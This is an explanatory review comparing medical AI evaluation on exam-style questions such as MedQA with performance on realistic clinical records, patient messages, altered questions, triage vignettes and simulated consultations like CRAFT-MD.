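# Exam questions versus real clinical inputs in the evaluation of medical AI

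## Exam questions, clinical records and patients' own words

Large language models are AI systems that take in and produce text, and patients and doctors now ask them medical questions. Researchers have mostly tested the models with exam questions written for medical students. These questions are easy to mark, each has an agreed answer, and doctors know what a pass means. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, cite a survey of 761 evaluations of language models in medicine, of which only 5% used data from real patient care.

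The best models now get nearly all of these exam questions right. In ordinary life, doctors and chatbots instead work with worried messages that leave out the important symptom, long hospital records full of copied text, and conversations in which the key fact comes up only if somebody asks. The *format gap* is the difference between a model's performance on clinical problems in exam form and its performance on the same or comparable problems in realistic form. Anyone who argues that a model is ready for clinical use because it passed an exam assumes that this gap is small.

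### How an exam item is built

Doctors in the United States need to pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to practise. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) develops questions for it and teaches medical faculty to write their own. In its item-writing guide, the NBME (2021) divides a question, or "item", into a stem and a set of options. The stem starts with a *vignette*, a short written case that gives the relevant facts about a patient in order, and ends with a lead-in, the question itself. The options are one correct answer and three to seven wrong ones, called distractors.

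One of the guide's sample questions describes a 32-year-old man whose arms and legs have grown weaker over four days. He had a respiratory infection ten days earlier. The weakness is the same on both sides, his sense of touch is intact and his reflexes are absent. The examinee must choose the most likely diagnosis, which is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The wrong options include polio and myasthenia gravis.

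The facts in a vignette follow a fixed order: age and gender, place of care, symptom, duration, history, physical findings, test results, and any first treatment. Everything relevant belongs in the stem. Writers also check their questions against a "cover-the-options" rule, which requires that a candidate who knows the subject can usually name the answer without seeing the options.

Examiners write questions this way because a licensing score has to be reproducible and should depend on what the candidate knows about medicine. NBME once used true-false items as well, but candidates had to guess where the writer had drawn the line between true and false, and reviewers kept changing the answer key. In one-best-answer questions, distractors may be partly right, as long as experts agree that they are less right than the key. The guide also tells writers to take ideas from real patients without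 following them closely, because real cases often have atypical features and misleading findings. Patients in vignettes should also tell the truth, because doctors judge honesty from cues that a written case cannot convey. A writer should therefore not say that a man "claims" to drink one beer a night.

Each of these rules removes something that would make the score less precise, but much of what they remove is part of a doctor's work. The guide does accept some irrelevant detail in a vignette, allow atypical features for advanced candidates, and describe sets of two or three items in which a case unfolds over time. Its standard question is still a complete and truthful case with one defensible answer.

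Most exam scores quoted for language models come from a collection of such items called MedQA. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) gathered 12,723 English-language questions in the USMLE style from real and mock exams that were free to read online. They deleted one wrong option at random from each question, which left four, and set aside 1,273 questions as a test set that researchers still use to compare models. The questions average 117 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). In a sample of 100 questions, 98 described a patient and the other two asked for a single fact. Jin and colleagues presented the patient cases as a proxy for clinical practice from the beginning, writing that they "simulate the realistic clinical settings".

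### What records and messages contain

An *electronic health record* (EHR) is a hospital's or clinic's stored notes, test results, medication lists and reports on a patient. Doctors, nurses and front-desk staff each add a note for each contact with the patient, but no one writes the record as a whole. The software files the notes mainly by date and author, not by medical problem.

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analyzed 104 million notes on nearly two million patients at one US health system. The median record was 4,285 words long, more than thirty times the length of an average MedQA question. The mean was 16,826 words, because some patients have very long records. The researchers identified copied text by looking for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes.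 By that measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicate, and the share grew from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. The method misses paraphrase, so it probably understates the repetition, although some of the text it flags comes from shared templates. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports that clinicians at one academic medical center typed only 29.4% of their note text directly in 2018, while 55.9% came from templates and the rest was copied.

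Steinkamp and colleagues attribute this copying to the need for a new note at each visit, not to laziness. Copying is the main way to keep old but still valid information in view, but it also spreads errors through the record and makes it hard to tell which sentences are current. Other facts appear only in places where few people look. The average telephone note added only 42 new words.

An emergency department note covers a single visit. The clinician writes it in shorthand, often between patients, and may not reach a firm diagnosis, because the urgent job is to rule out dangerous causes and decide the *disposition*, the recommended next step for a patient, from self-care to calling an ambulance. A patient's own message contains no examination findings and usually no test results. Patients choose what to mention based on what worries them, and they may have their own theory about the cause.

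### One case in four forms

The following case is invented. As an exam item it might read:

> A 74-year-old woman comes to the office because of a 3-week history of headache over the right temple. She also has jaw pain when she chews. Yesterday she lost vision in her right eye for 5 minutes. She takes amlodipine for hypertension. Temperature is 37.4°C, pulse is 82/min, and blood pressure is 138/80 mm Hg. The scalp is tender over the right temple. Visual acuity is normal. Erythrocyte sedimentation rate is 92 mm/h. Which of the following is the most appropriate immediate pharmacotherapy?
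>
> (A) Carbamazepine (B) Ibuprofen (C) Methylprednisolone (D) Sumatriptan

The answer is C, a steroid. The woman probably has giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness, and doctors start treatment before confirming the diagnosis. Her sedimentation rate (ESR), a blood test for inflammation, is very high.

In the hospital's record, the same facts might lie in three places:

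> ED note, Sat: 74F, HTN, OA, remote migraine. c/o HA x3 wk, "like my old ones". Jaw pain, ?TMJ, has dentist appt. ROS: neg fever, wt loss, vision changes. Neuro nonfocal. Labs sent. Imp: HA, likely migraine. Ibuprofen PRN, d/c home, f/u PCP.
>
> Phone, front desk, Mon: Pt asking re new glasses. R eye "went dark" few min Sun, fine now. Told to call optician.
>
> Lab, resulted after d/c: ESR 92 (H). Hgb 10.9 (L).

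Here "HA" means headache, "TMJ" the jaw joint, "ROS" the list of symptoms the doctor asks about, and "d/c" discharge. If the ROS line came from a template, it records no trouble with vision even though nobody asked. The loss of sight on Sunday also makes the line out of date.

The woman might instead write to her clinic, or to a chatbot:

> Hi, I've had this headache for weeks and my jaw kills me every time I eat, so I think it's the tooth my dentist is keeping an eye on. Ibuprofen takes the edge off but I had an ulcer years ago and I don't want to overdo it. I need new glasses as well, my right eye keeps playing up. Is there anything stronger I can get at the pharmacy?

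Or she might start by asking only, "Can I take ibuprofen with amlodipine?" A reply about blood pressure could be accurate and still miss the disease. To find it, whoever replies has to ask why she needs ibuprofen, then where it hurts, what sets off the pain, and whether her sight has changed.

| Fact | Exam item | Record | Message | First line of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache for three weeks | Stated | Stated, taken for migraine | Stated loosely | Absent |
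| Jaw pain on chewing | Stated | Jaw pain only, blamed on the joint | Stated, blamed on a tooth | Absent |
| Brief loss of sight | Stated | In a phone note; the ED note denies it | Hinted at | Absent |
| Tender scalp | Stated | No sign that anyone checked | Absent | Absent |
| High ESR | Stated | In a late result | Absent | Absent |
| Old stomach ulcer | Absent | Absent | Stated | Absent |

In the last row, by contrast, the tidy version leaves out the ulcer, which matters to anyone about to recommend ibuprofen or a steroid.

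### Five differences

Exam questions differ from clinical records and patients' own words in the answer options, the selection of facts, the language and noise, the need to gather information, and whether a person has to understand and act on the answer.

The answer options give the candidate a ready-made *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms at a given stage. In a list of drugs, for example, carbamazepine suggests a nerve disorder of the face and sumatriptan suggests migraine. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, name this as a limit of their own test, because the model only selects among possibilities that somebody else has already identified. A *free-response question* has no options, so the model must name the diagnosis or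 action itself. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, found that accuracy drops steeply in that format.

The examiner selects the relevant facts before the candidate sees the question. Freyer and colleagues point out that exam items also assume the supplied facts are enough to settle the answer, whereas a real record may leave the decision open. Whether the relevant facts have been picked out is separate from whether they are present at all. In a *full-information setting*, the model has everything needed for the diagnosis at the start. The exam item above is an example. The three-part record is arguably another, but its reader has to find the two lines that matter and distrust a third.

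An example in the NBME guide shows how language and noise affect human candidates. Examiners set two versions of an item about a child with a kidney disorder. The short one used the terms "generalized edema and ascites" (swelling, and fluid in the abdomen). The long one, still only a few lines, described swollen eyes and ankles and a distended abdomen with a "positive fluid wave", and added a pulse and a breathing rate. The disease, the options and the blood results were the same. Among the top fifth of candidates, 98% answered correctly on each version, but among the bottom fifth, 82% answered correctly on the short version and 66% on the long one. Turning raw findings into medical terms is a skill, and a vignette that supplies the terms does not test it.

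*Information gathering* means choosing which questions to ask, or which examinations and tests to request, before deciding. Ordinary exam questions don't require it. It is necessary in a *multi-turn conversation*, where facts emerge over several messages. Researchers often study information gathering with a *simulated patient*, a language model or trained actor that plays a patient from a written case.

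The exam also ends once the candidate picks an answer. In practice, a correct answer may still not lead to the right treatment, because the user has to act on it. In the invented case, the woman has to understand that a problem she blames on a tooth and old glasses needs treatment today, and then go and get it. If the user is a doctor, he has to read the advice, weigh it against his own opinion and prescribe.

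Few studies change one of the five factors and hold the rest fixed. Testing a model on hospital notes changes which facts it sees and how they are worded, but the model may not have to ask any questions. With a simulated patient, the model does have to ask questions, but the underlying case is often as tidy as a vignette. A drop in performance in one kind of study therefore does not predict a drop in another.

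### MedQA scores from 2020 to 2026

The best scores on the English questions rose by nearly 60 points from 2020 to 2024 and by less than one point over the next two years. In 2020 Jin and colleagues' best system, a small language model paired with a search engine for medical textbooks, scored 36.7%, where guessing gets 25%. Nananukul and Kejriwal list the scores that followed. The best specially trained model of 2022 scored 50.3%, and OpenAI's Codex reached 60.2% that year, just over the human pass mark of 60%. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.1% and Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%, about level with the 87% given for human experts. Google's Med-Gemini reached 91% in 2024, according to *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), and Gong and colleagues report 96% for OpenAI's o1-preview. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 95.84% in *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026). In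 October 2026 Freyer and colleagues measured 96.86% for GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the 28 configurations they tried.

A test in this state is saturated, meaning that the leading models all score too close to the maximum for their scores to distinguish them. A score of 96.86% on 1,273 questions means 40 mistakes, and the margin of error on such a score is about one point, or 13 questions, either way. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested a different set of models in September 2026 and found the top four between 93.95% and 94.66%, with overlapping margins. Twelve of their models, some of them small, all solved the same 668 MedQA questions, 52% of the test. Those questions cannot be used to rank the twelve. NBME gives the same reasoning for human exams, where an item that more than 95% of candidates answer correctly provides little information about them.

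The remaining errors and score differences among the top models are partly noise. Across the four question sets that Nananukul and Kejriwal used, all twelve models answered the same 107 questions incorrectly. When they used a newer model to audit the answer keys, it flagged 65 of those 107 keys as wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Scores also depend on the testing set-up. *MedQA* (2026), a results page from the independent testing company Vals AI, lists Llama 4 Maverick at 43.30% on the company's own sample of MedQA questions, while Nananukul and Kejriwal report 89.87% for the same model on the standard test. Medical knowledge cannot explain a difference of that size. On the Vals AI page, the top nine models are within half a point of one another, and o1, from 2024, ranks ahead of several newer models. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

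*Contamination*, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, is an obvious possible explanation for scores this high. MedQA has been public since 2020, and *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 99.21% of its test questions overlap with text in one large open training collection. The paper's own results suggest that leaked questions are not the main explanation. It used 7,485 official German exam items with restricted access, each with five options. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.31% on the first state examination and 98.37% on the second. Students averaged 71% and 75% on the text-only items. Models that score this high on items with far less public exposure have mastered this kind of exam.

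Cirkel and colleagues could still distinguish the leading models by using the 323 text items from the second examination that at least two top models had missed. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%, Claude Opus 4.6 83% and GPT-5.4 80%. Choosing items that the models had missed guarantees lower scores, so these figures are useful for little besides ranking. Ranking is also separate from *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users take it to measure. A harder set of exam items could rank the leading models perfectly and still give each of them a complete vignette and a list of options.

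## Exam questions with the wording or answer format changed

Researchers test how much a model's score depends on the answer options or the tidy wording by changing one feature of an exam question and keeping its medical content the same. The same model answers both versions, so any difference in accuracy beyond ordinary run-to-run variation comes from the change.

However, the comparison does not show why accuracy changed. An altered question may be harder for both doctors and models, or it may no longer have one right answer.

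### Withholding the options

In September 2026 Nananukul and Kejriwal gave fourteen models 3,076 questions in the usual multiple-choice form, then repeated 2,576 of the questions without the options. Those 2,576 came from MedQA, MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) and MedBullets (clinical cases for students preparing for American board exams). The other 500 can only be answered yes, no or maybe, so removing the options would have changed nothing.

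Mean accuracy across the twelve models in the main comparison fell from 82.3% with the answer options to 50.9% without them, with individual models losing roughly 24 to 40 points. The two that lost most were versions of MedGemma, which Google built for medicine. GPT-5.6 Luna stayed in first place, but the paper's accuracy and cost figures imply that it fell from about 90% to about 66%. Each company's larger model led its smaller one by 10.1 points with the options and by 13.4 without them, so multiple-choice scores understate the gap between large and small models.

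Another language model marked the free-text answers by comparing each one with the key. Marking errors are unlikely to explain much of the drop. An outside expert (a veterinarian) agreed with 49 of 50 sampled verdicts, and the marking model accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word.

A more serious problem is that some of the questions make no sense without their options. One MedMCQA item asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth. Many statements about that tooth are true, and no dentist could guess which one the examiner wanted. The NBME's cover-the-options rule is meant to keep such items out of its own exams, but Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the options on every question in the three sets. Scores therefore fell by an average of 31 points partly because models could not produce answers they can recognize, and partly because nobody could answer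 some of the questions without the options. The unanswerable questions probably account for the smaller part of the drop, since it still averaged around 28 points on MedBullets, where every question describes a patient.

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, avoided the problem by converting to open-ended form only the questions that can be answered without seeing the options. They tested 21 downloadable models and no flagship commercial ones. The best, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 63% on the open-ended questions and 75% on the complete exams in their usual form. The two sets of questions differ, so the 12-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of the format. Medical experts accepted 220 of the 743 answers they checked, while the model used for marking accepted 270 of them, which suggests that the open-ended scores are somewhat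 too high. The experts also rejected 167 of 1,200 samples because the question was invalid.

### Removing the correct answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked that the new option was correct, 68 questions remained. Six models answered these in both the original and modified forms.

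All six models did worse on the altered version. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%.

Bedi and colleagues argue that the change should not affect a model that reasons, because it would work out the diagnosis and choose the new option when that diagnosis was not listed. They argue that a model whose accuracy falls must have been matching the question to familiar answer patterns.

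This inference is too quick. In a one-best-answer item, the wrong options may be partly right, so deleting the best answer can make the second-best option the right choice. Suppose the list for the woman with giant cell arteritis had offered both intravenous methylprednisolone and a steroid tablet. If the methylprednisolone were removed, a sensible doctor would choose the tablet over "none". The clinician's check discarded 32 questions, including the clearest cases of this kind. In the remaining 68, the task still changed from picking the best of four options to ruling out the other three with enough confidence to reject the whole list. That is harder for people too, and no people took the test for comparison.

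Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, expect humans to cope well with changes like these but did not test this. They concede that a "none of the above" option placed next to the correct answer would confuse human candidates, who have learned habits about such options. They tested eight models on sets of 100 questions that the models had already answered correctly, so every mistake was a change from right to wrong. All eight often failed when no correct option remained. When the choice of "none" appeared only in the instructions and not as a lettered option, most kept to the right conclusion less than 40% of the time. A list of lettered options seems to make a model more likely to choose one, which is sensible in an exam but dangerous in a clinic.

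Lasik and colleagues made the same replacement on thousands of Polish exam questions, using a program to select and rewrite them. On the English version of the final exam for medical graduates, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 83% to 14% and Qwen3.5-122B's from 89% to 57%. If the Polish questions resemble MedQA's, a fair number of the altered items have a defensible answer among the remaining options. The score of Microsoft's MediPhi, a small model, rose from 33% to 61% on the Polish version because the model was strongly biased toward "none". A model that chose "none" every time would score 100%, so experiments of this kind need a further control in which "none" is a wrong option.

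The same team also altered questions in which each option is a combination, such as "statements 1 and 2". They removed the combinations, asked for every true statement, and gave credit only when the whole answer was correct. On questions of this type in the English version of the medical graduates' exam, Qwen3.5-122B fell from 84% to 63%. Some of that drop comes from the scoring itself. Three statements allow eight combinations, whereas the exam had listed five, and a model that judges each of four statements correctly 90% of the time will get all four right only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Across all the altered multiple-choice questions, this model dropped from 77% to 47%, but the 30-point drop does not measure how much of its score came from tricks.

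### Looking for memorized questions

Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers look for contamination indirectly.

Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only a question's four answer options and asked it to write the question. The strongest models produced a match for about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest for 9.3%. A model could produce a match without having memorized the question, just as a doctor shown carbamazepine, ibuprofen, methylprednisolone and sumatriptan could guess that the question concerns a headache. The matches contained on average only 18.5% of the original's words, on a measure that gives rare words more weight, which looks more like inference than recitation.

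They then compared each model's accuracy on the questions it could and could not reconstruct. The averages were 88.4% and 81.0% with the options visible, and 62.9% and 48.4% with the options hidden. Familiarity may account for some of this advantage, but easy questions are also easier to reconstruct, and the design cannot separate the two effects. Each model failed to reconstruct at least 73% of the questions, and its accuracy on those stayed close to its overall score, so memory may add a few points to these scores but does not produce most of them.

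The Polish team used a different test on six models, with graduation exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026. Its estimates of exposure ranged from about 3% to 26.5% and were no lower for the newest exam. Llama 3.3 70B came out before the 2026 exam existed, yet its estimated exposure to that exam was 13.5% to 18%. The test can evidently produce estimates this high without any leak, so they are poor evidence that the older exams leaked.

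Shuffling the options is a cruder check for memorization. A model that has memorized "the answer is C" will fail when the answer moves to A. Wen and colleagues found that large models mostly kept their answers after a shuffle, while small ones often did not. The small models did better when the researchers reworded the question instead. The researchers conclude that small models contain the medical knowledge but rely on memorized answers when the question looks familiar.

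### Irrelevant sentences, typos and tone

Other experiments add material that a doctor should ignore. The method comes from *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, in which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted irrelevant facts into school arithmetic word problems and saw accuracy fall sharply.

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, did the same with MedQA. For each question, they took a medical term from one of the wrong options and had GPT-4o write an irrelevant sentence using it. In one set, the term had a non-medical meaning, as in a patient whose zodiac sign is Cancer. In the other, the condition affected a person or animal other than the patient, such as an aunt's fish that had a heart attack. Compared with the original questions, accuracy fell by 1.3% to 17.9%, depending on the model.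 Commercial models lost just under 4% on average and general open models nearly 11%. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference, although Shi and colleagues had found that it helped in arithmetic.

In one example, a six-year-old boy has painful, bloody urine, and the question asks which kind of virus is responsible. The added sentence reports a joke in which he compares the twists of a detective story to single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this a hint and chose the option with single-stranded DNA, while noting that the virus in question does not usually infect the urinary tract. This reasoning is absurd as medicine but less so as exam technique, because examiners do not normally mention DNA by accident in a question about DNA viruses. The added sentence also points to a specific wrong option, which real patients' stray remarks do only by chance. The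 experiment therefore probably overstates how much ordinary chatter would mislead a model.

Other additions to the questions are closer to the information patients bring with them. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that including a wrong outside opinion lowers the models' accuracy on MedQA cases, and that accuracy falls further when the user states the opinion as fact than when the user hedges.

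Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed only how patients' messages were written. They made nine altered copies of each of 61 questions from cancer patients, which included clinical summaries written by GPT-4, and 147 health posts from Reddit. Some copies had typos, extra spaces or no capitals. Others used anxious or dramatic language, or swapped or removed the patient's gender where it had no bearing on the illness. GPT-4 and three open models then advised whether each patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other resource.

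Language models can give different advice when given the same message twice. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore ran the unaltered messages again and counted only the changes beyond that natural variation. The alterations changed the advice on whether to manage at home in about 7% more cases than rerunning the original messages did. Dramatic language had the largest effect, at 13%. In about 4% more cases, the model wrongly told a patient to stay at home when clinicians would have escalated care. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so errors in the other direction must have become rarer, and accuracy alone would not have shown the shift toward less care.

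However, tone can carry some clinical content. A doctor might also respond differently to "maybe a bit breathless, I'm not sure" than to a flat statement, and would sometimes be right to. The typos and extra spaces are cleaner evidence, and they changed the home-care advice by 7.0% and 6.4%. A small Llama model did part of the rewriting and sorted all the advice into categories, which adds some noise.

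The same team altered 1,333 cases from CRAFT-MD, a set of simulated consultations, and asked for a diagnosis without giving answer options. Accuracy on the plain vignettes fell by 7.5 points on average. The drop was nearly the same for every alteration, including 7.7 points both for removing capitals and for swapping the patient's gender. Gourabathina and colleagues read this as general brittleness, not as an effect of any particular change. An unnoticed difference between the baseline run and all the altered runs would also produce this pattern.

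Few studies compare models with humans, though such comparisons would settle much of this. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares clinicians' treatment decisions with those of models when the patient's gender or the style or format of the case changes. It also warns that reformatting a case can hide or play down clinical information, and a changed decision may then be the right response.

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Microsoft researchers tested six flagship models on six medical benchmarks that combine text with images, and removed information the models should have needed. The models often chose the correct answer without the image. They also changed their answers after trivial edits to the prompt and gave convincing but faulty explanations. Correct answers without the image are in one respect better evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy on altered questions, because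 the drop could mean that the alterations made the questions harder. But correct answers without the image don't necessarily show memorization, since the age and symptoms in the text may already make one diagnosis much more likely than the others.

### Triage advice and the answer scale

*Triage* means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbot's triage with 60 vignettes. Each vignette had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, added an obstacle such as lack of insurance, or added a relative's remark that the symptoms were minor. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

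In borderline cases, the relative's remark raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all of the changed answers stayed within the range that doctors had accepted. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one. The most worrying result involved a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 variants that gave only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 that also included normal blood results, which should have been a harmless addition.

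News coverage focused on another figure from the study, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than they needed. The figure comes from 64 answers to four vignettes, which describe an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. The asthma vignettes account for 28 of the 33 errors.

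Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that requiring models to answer with a letter contributed to the triage failures. They ran the 60 vignettes, without the race, sex and other variations, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately. A second physician checked whether the patient-style versions kept the facts and the urgency, and the team replaced eight that did not.

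| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, while the emergency figure tripled. The free-text answers explain most of this. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unobtainable. Two other language models converted each answer to a letter, and they often scored this one as C, which meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage was a C of this kind. About 60% of all the free-text answers made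 the urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report, which a four-letter scale cannot record.

Allowing free-text answers doesn't always lower the score, and the effect varies by model. In an earlier experiment on an asthma case that the team wrote itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 runs with letter answers and in all 25 with free text. Two Claude models recommended it in all 25 runs in both formats.

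Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that each format produced a new answer, so they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. They also did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results do not show that it is safe. The reference answers are also open to dispute, since a clinician who reviewed 15 contested answers chose an urgency level within the official range for only six. The 52% comes from four vignettes under one scoring scheme, so it does not measure how often the product misses emergencies.

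Changing the instructions given to a model can also change its accuracy. In the 2026 study *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, prompts modeled on human reasoning raised the share of self-care cases that models recognized from 13% to as much as 30%. The models still recognized at least 98% of emergencies, though the study had only two emergency cases.

### Scoring whole cases

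An exam that scores diagnosis and treatment separately gives half marks when only one is right, even though that could harm a patient. Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, took 189 cases from the Chinese licensing exam, each with two to four linked questions, for a total of 473 questions. They scored four models both by question and by case, counting a case as correct only if every answer was right.

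DeepSeek-R1 answered 89.9% of the questions correctly but got only 79.9% of the cases fully right. For GPT-4o the figures were 83.5% and 65.6%.

Simple arithmetic predicts a gap of this size. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p* and its errors are independent, it gets all *k* questions in a case right with probability *p*^*k*. At 90% per question, that gives 81% for two questions, 73% for three and 66% for four. The exam had 101 cases with two questions, 81 with three and 7 with four, so the weighted average is 77%. Cha and colleagues did the same calculation using separate accuracies for shorter and longer cases, and predicted 76.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 64.4% for GPT-4o, slightly below what the models achieved.

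The researchers put each question in a separate conversation, so a wrong diagnosis could not carry over into the treatment question. The drop in accuracy from single questions to whole cases is therefore not evidence that models lose track of a long case. Under the same assumption, a human candidate at the exam's 60% pass mark would also get only about 29% of these cases fully right.

Whole-case scoring is still useful because it shows how quickly small error rates add up. A model that is right 97% of the time, about the best MedQA score so far, would get through ten independent decisions without a mistake 74% of the time. The rate in real care could be higher or lower because decisions there, unlike separate exam questions, affect each other. A later test result can expose an early mistake, and an early mistake can spoil every decision after it.

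### Do newer models drop less?

In most of these experiments, stronger models, which tend to be newer, lose fewer points. In Bedi and colleagues' experiment, the two reasoning models lost 9 and 16 points, while the other four models lost at least 26. Vishwanath and colleagues found that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the hardest to distract, and that a model's ordinary MedQA score explained about half of the variation in how well it resisted distraction. On the altered Polish multiple-choice questions, Qwen3.5-122B lost about 30 points and the older Llama 3.3 70B lost about 44.

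A recent release date does not by itself make a model robust to these changes. Qwen3.5-9B belongs to the same 2026 family as the 122B version, yet it lost about 42 points, nearly as much as the old Llama. Reasoning training has mixed effects. Wen and colleagues compared three reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions were usually more consistent, but they could be less consistent when the researchers removed the surrounding cues from a question that was also reworded or had no right answer.

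Results for the leading models of the past year or so are mixed. *The Illusion of Readiness* reports that newer models can be at least as brittle as older ones, despite scoring higher. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max on cases with added noise, emotion and contradictions. Emotional language cut GPT-5's score on one of the study's measures by 39%, and in 5 of 40 cases GPT-5 alone abandoned a correct judgment when given a contradiction. But all four models were stable when deciding which problem was more urgent, with about 5% of judgments changing.

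The size of the remaining drop also depends on how the question is changed. Adding irrelevant sentences lowered the scores of the best models of 2025 by only a few points, but removing the answer options still lowered the score of GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, by about 24 points.

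## Simulated consultations and cases revealed in stages

An exam question without its answer options still gives the model every relevant fact at once. In a simulated consultation, the model must instead ask a simulated patient for the facts. In a staged case, researchers reveal them in a fixed order and question the model at each stage. This tests how the model reasons with partial information, but not how it gathers information, because the next findings arrive regardless of what it says.

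### How CRAFT-MD turns a vignette into a conversation

*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents CRAFT-MD, a framework that uses simulated consultations built from 2,000 vignettes. MedQA questions that ask for a diagnosis supplied 1,800 of the vignettes, and an online question bank on skin disease supplied 100. Dermatologists wrote the other 100 to include cases that the models could not have seen in training.

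The model under test plays the doctor. Its instructions are to ask one short question at a time, covering the patient's age and sex, symptoms, past illnesses, medications and, if necessary, family history. It should continue until it is "100% confident" and then name a single diagnosis without explaining it.

A second language model, the patient agent, is given the vignette. It answers in one sentence of everyday language, reveals only what the doctor model asks for, and is not allowed to invent symptoms. In the paper's example, a man in intensive care opens by saying he has a sudden rash with blisters on his chest and arms. He gives his age only when the doctor model asks.

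The conversation ends when the doctor model announces a diagnosis or sends a message without a question mark. The researchers then delete that diagnosis and ask for one again, either with the exam's four options or with none. Without options, a third model, the grader agent, compares the answer with the answer key. It gives no credit for an answer that names two diseases. It accepts a broader term than the key, such as "lymphoma" for Hodgkin's lymphoma, but rejects a narrower one because the vignette may not justify the extra detail.

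Johri and colleagues ran every vignette five times, which gave 10,000 conversations per model. Dermatologists read 180 conversations about skin disease. They judged the patient agent's answers relevant and complete 94% of the time and found technical language in 7% of conversations. Experts and the grader agent agreed on 93% of the diagnoses they both marked.

### Where GPT-4 lost accuracy

The models in the study are now outdated. GPT-4 was the November 2023 version, and the others (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and two versions of a small Mistral model) were weaker. Their scores are weak evidence about current models, but GPT-4's results show how the method can separate two causes of a drop in scores.

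| What GPT-4 received | Accuracy with four options | Accuracy without options |
|---|---|---|
| Full vignette | 0.820 | 0.486 |
| Conversation with the patient agent | 0.627 | 0.264 |
| Summary of that conversation | 0.669 | 0.272 |
| Patient's opening statement only | 0.520 | 0.133 |

When answer options were provided, GPT-4's score fell by 0.193 from the vignette to the conversation. The model may have failed to obtain some of the facts, or failed to combine facts scattered over many messages. To separate these causes, Johri and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the patient's answers as one vignette-style paragraph, adding nothing. GPT-4 scored 0.669 on these summaries, 0.042 higher than in the conversation. That left 0.151 of the loss, nearly four-fifths, which suggests that most of it came from facts GPT-4 never obtained.

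Without options, the loss was 0.222 and the summary recovered only 0.008, a difference that was not statistically significant.

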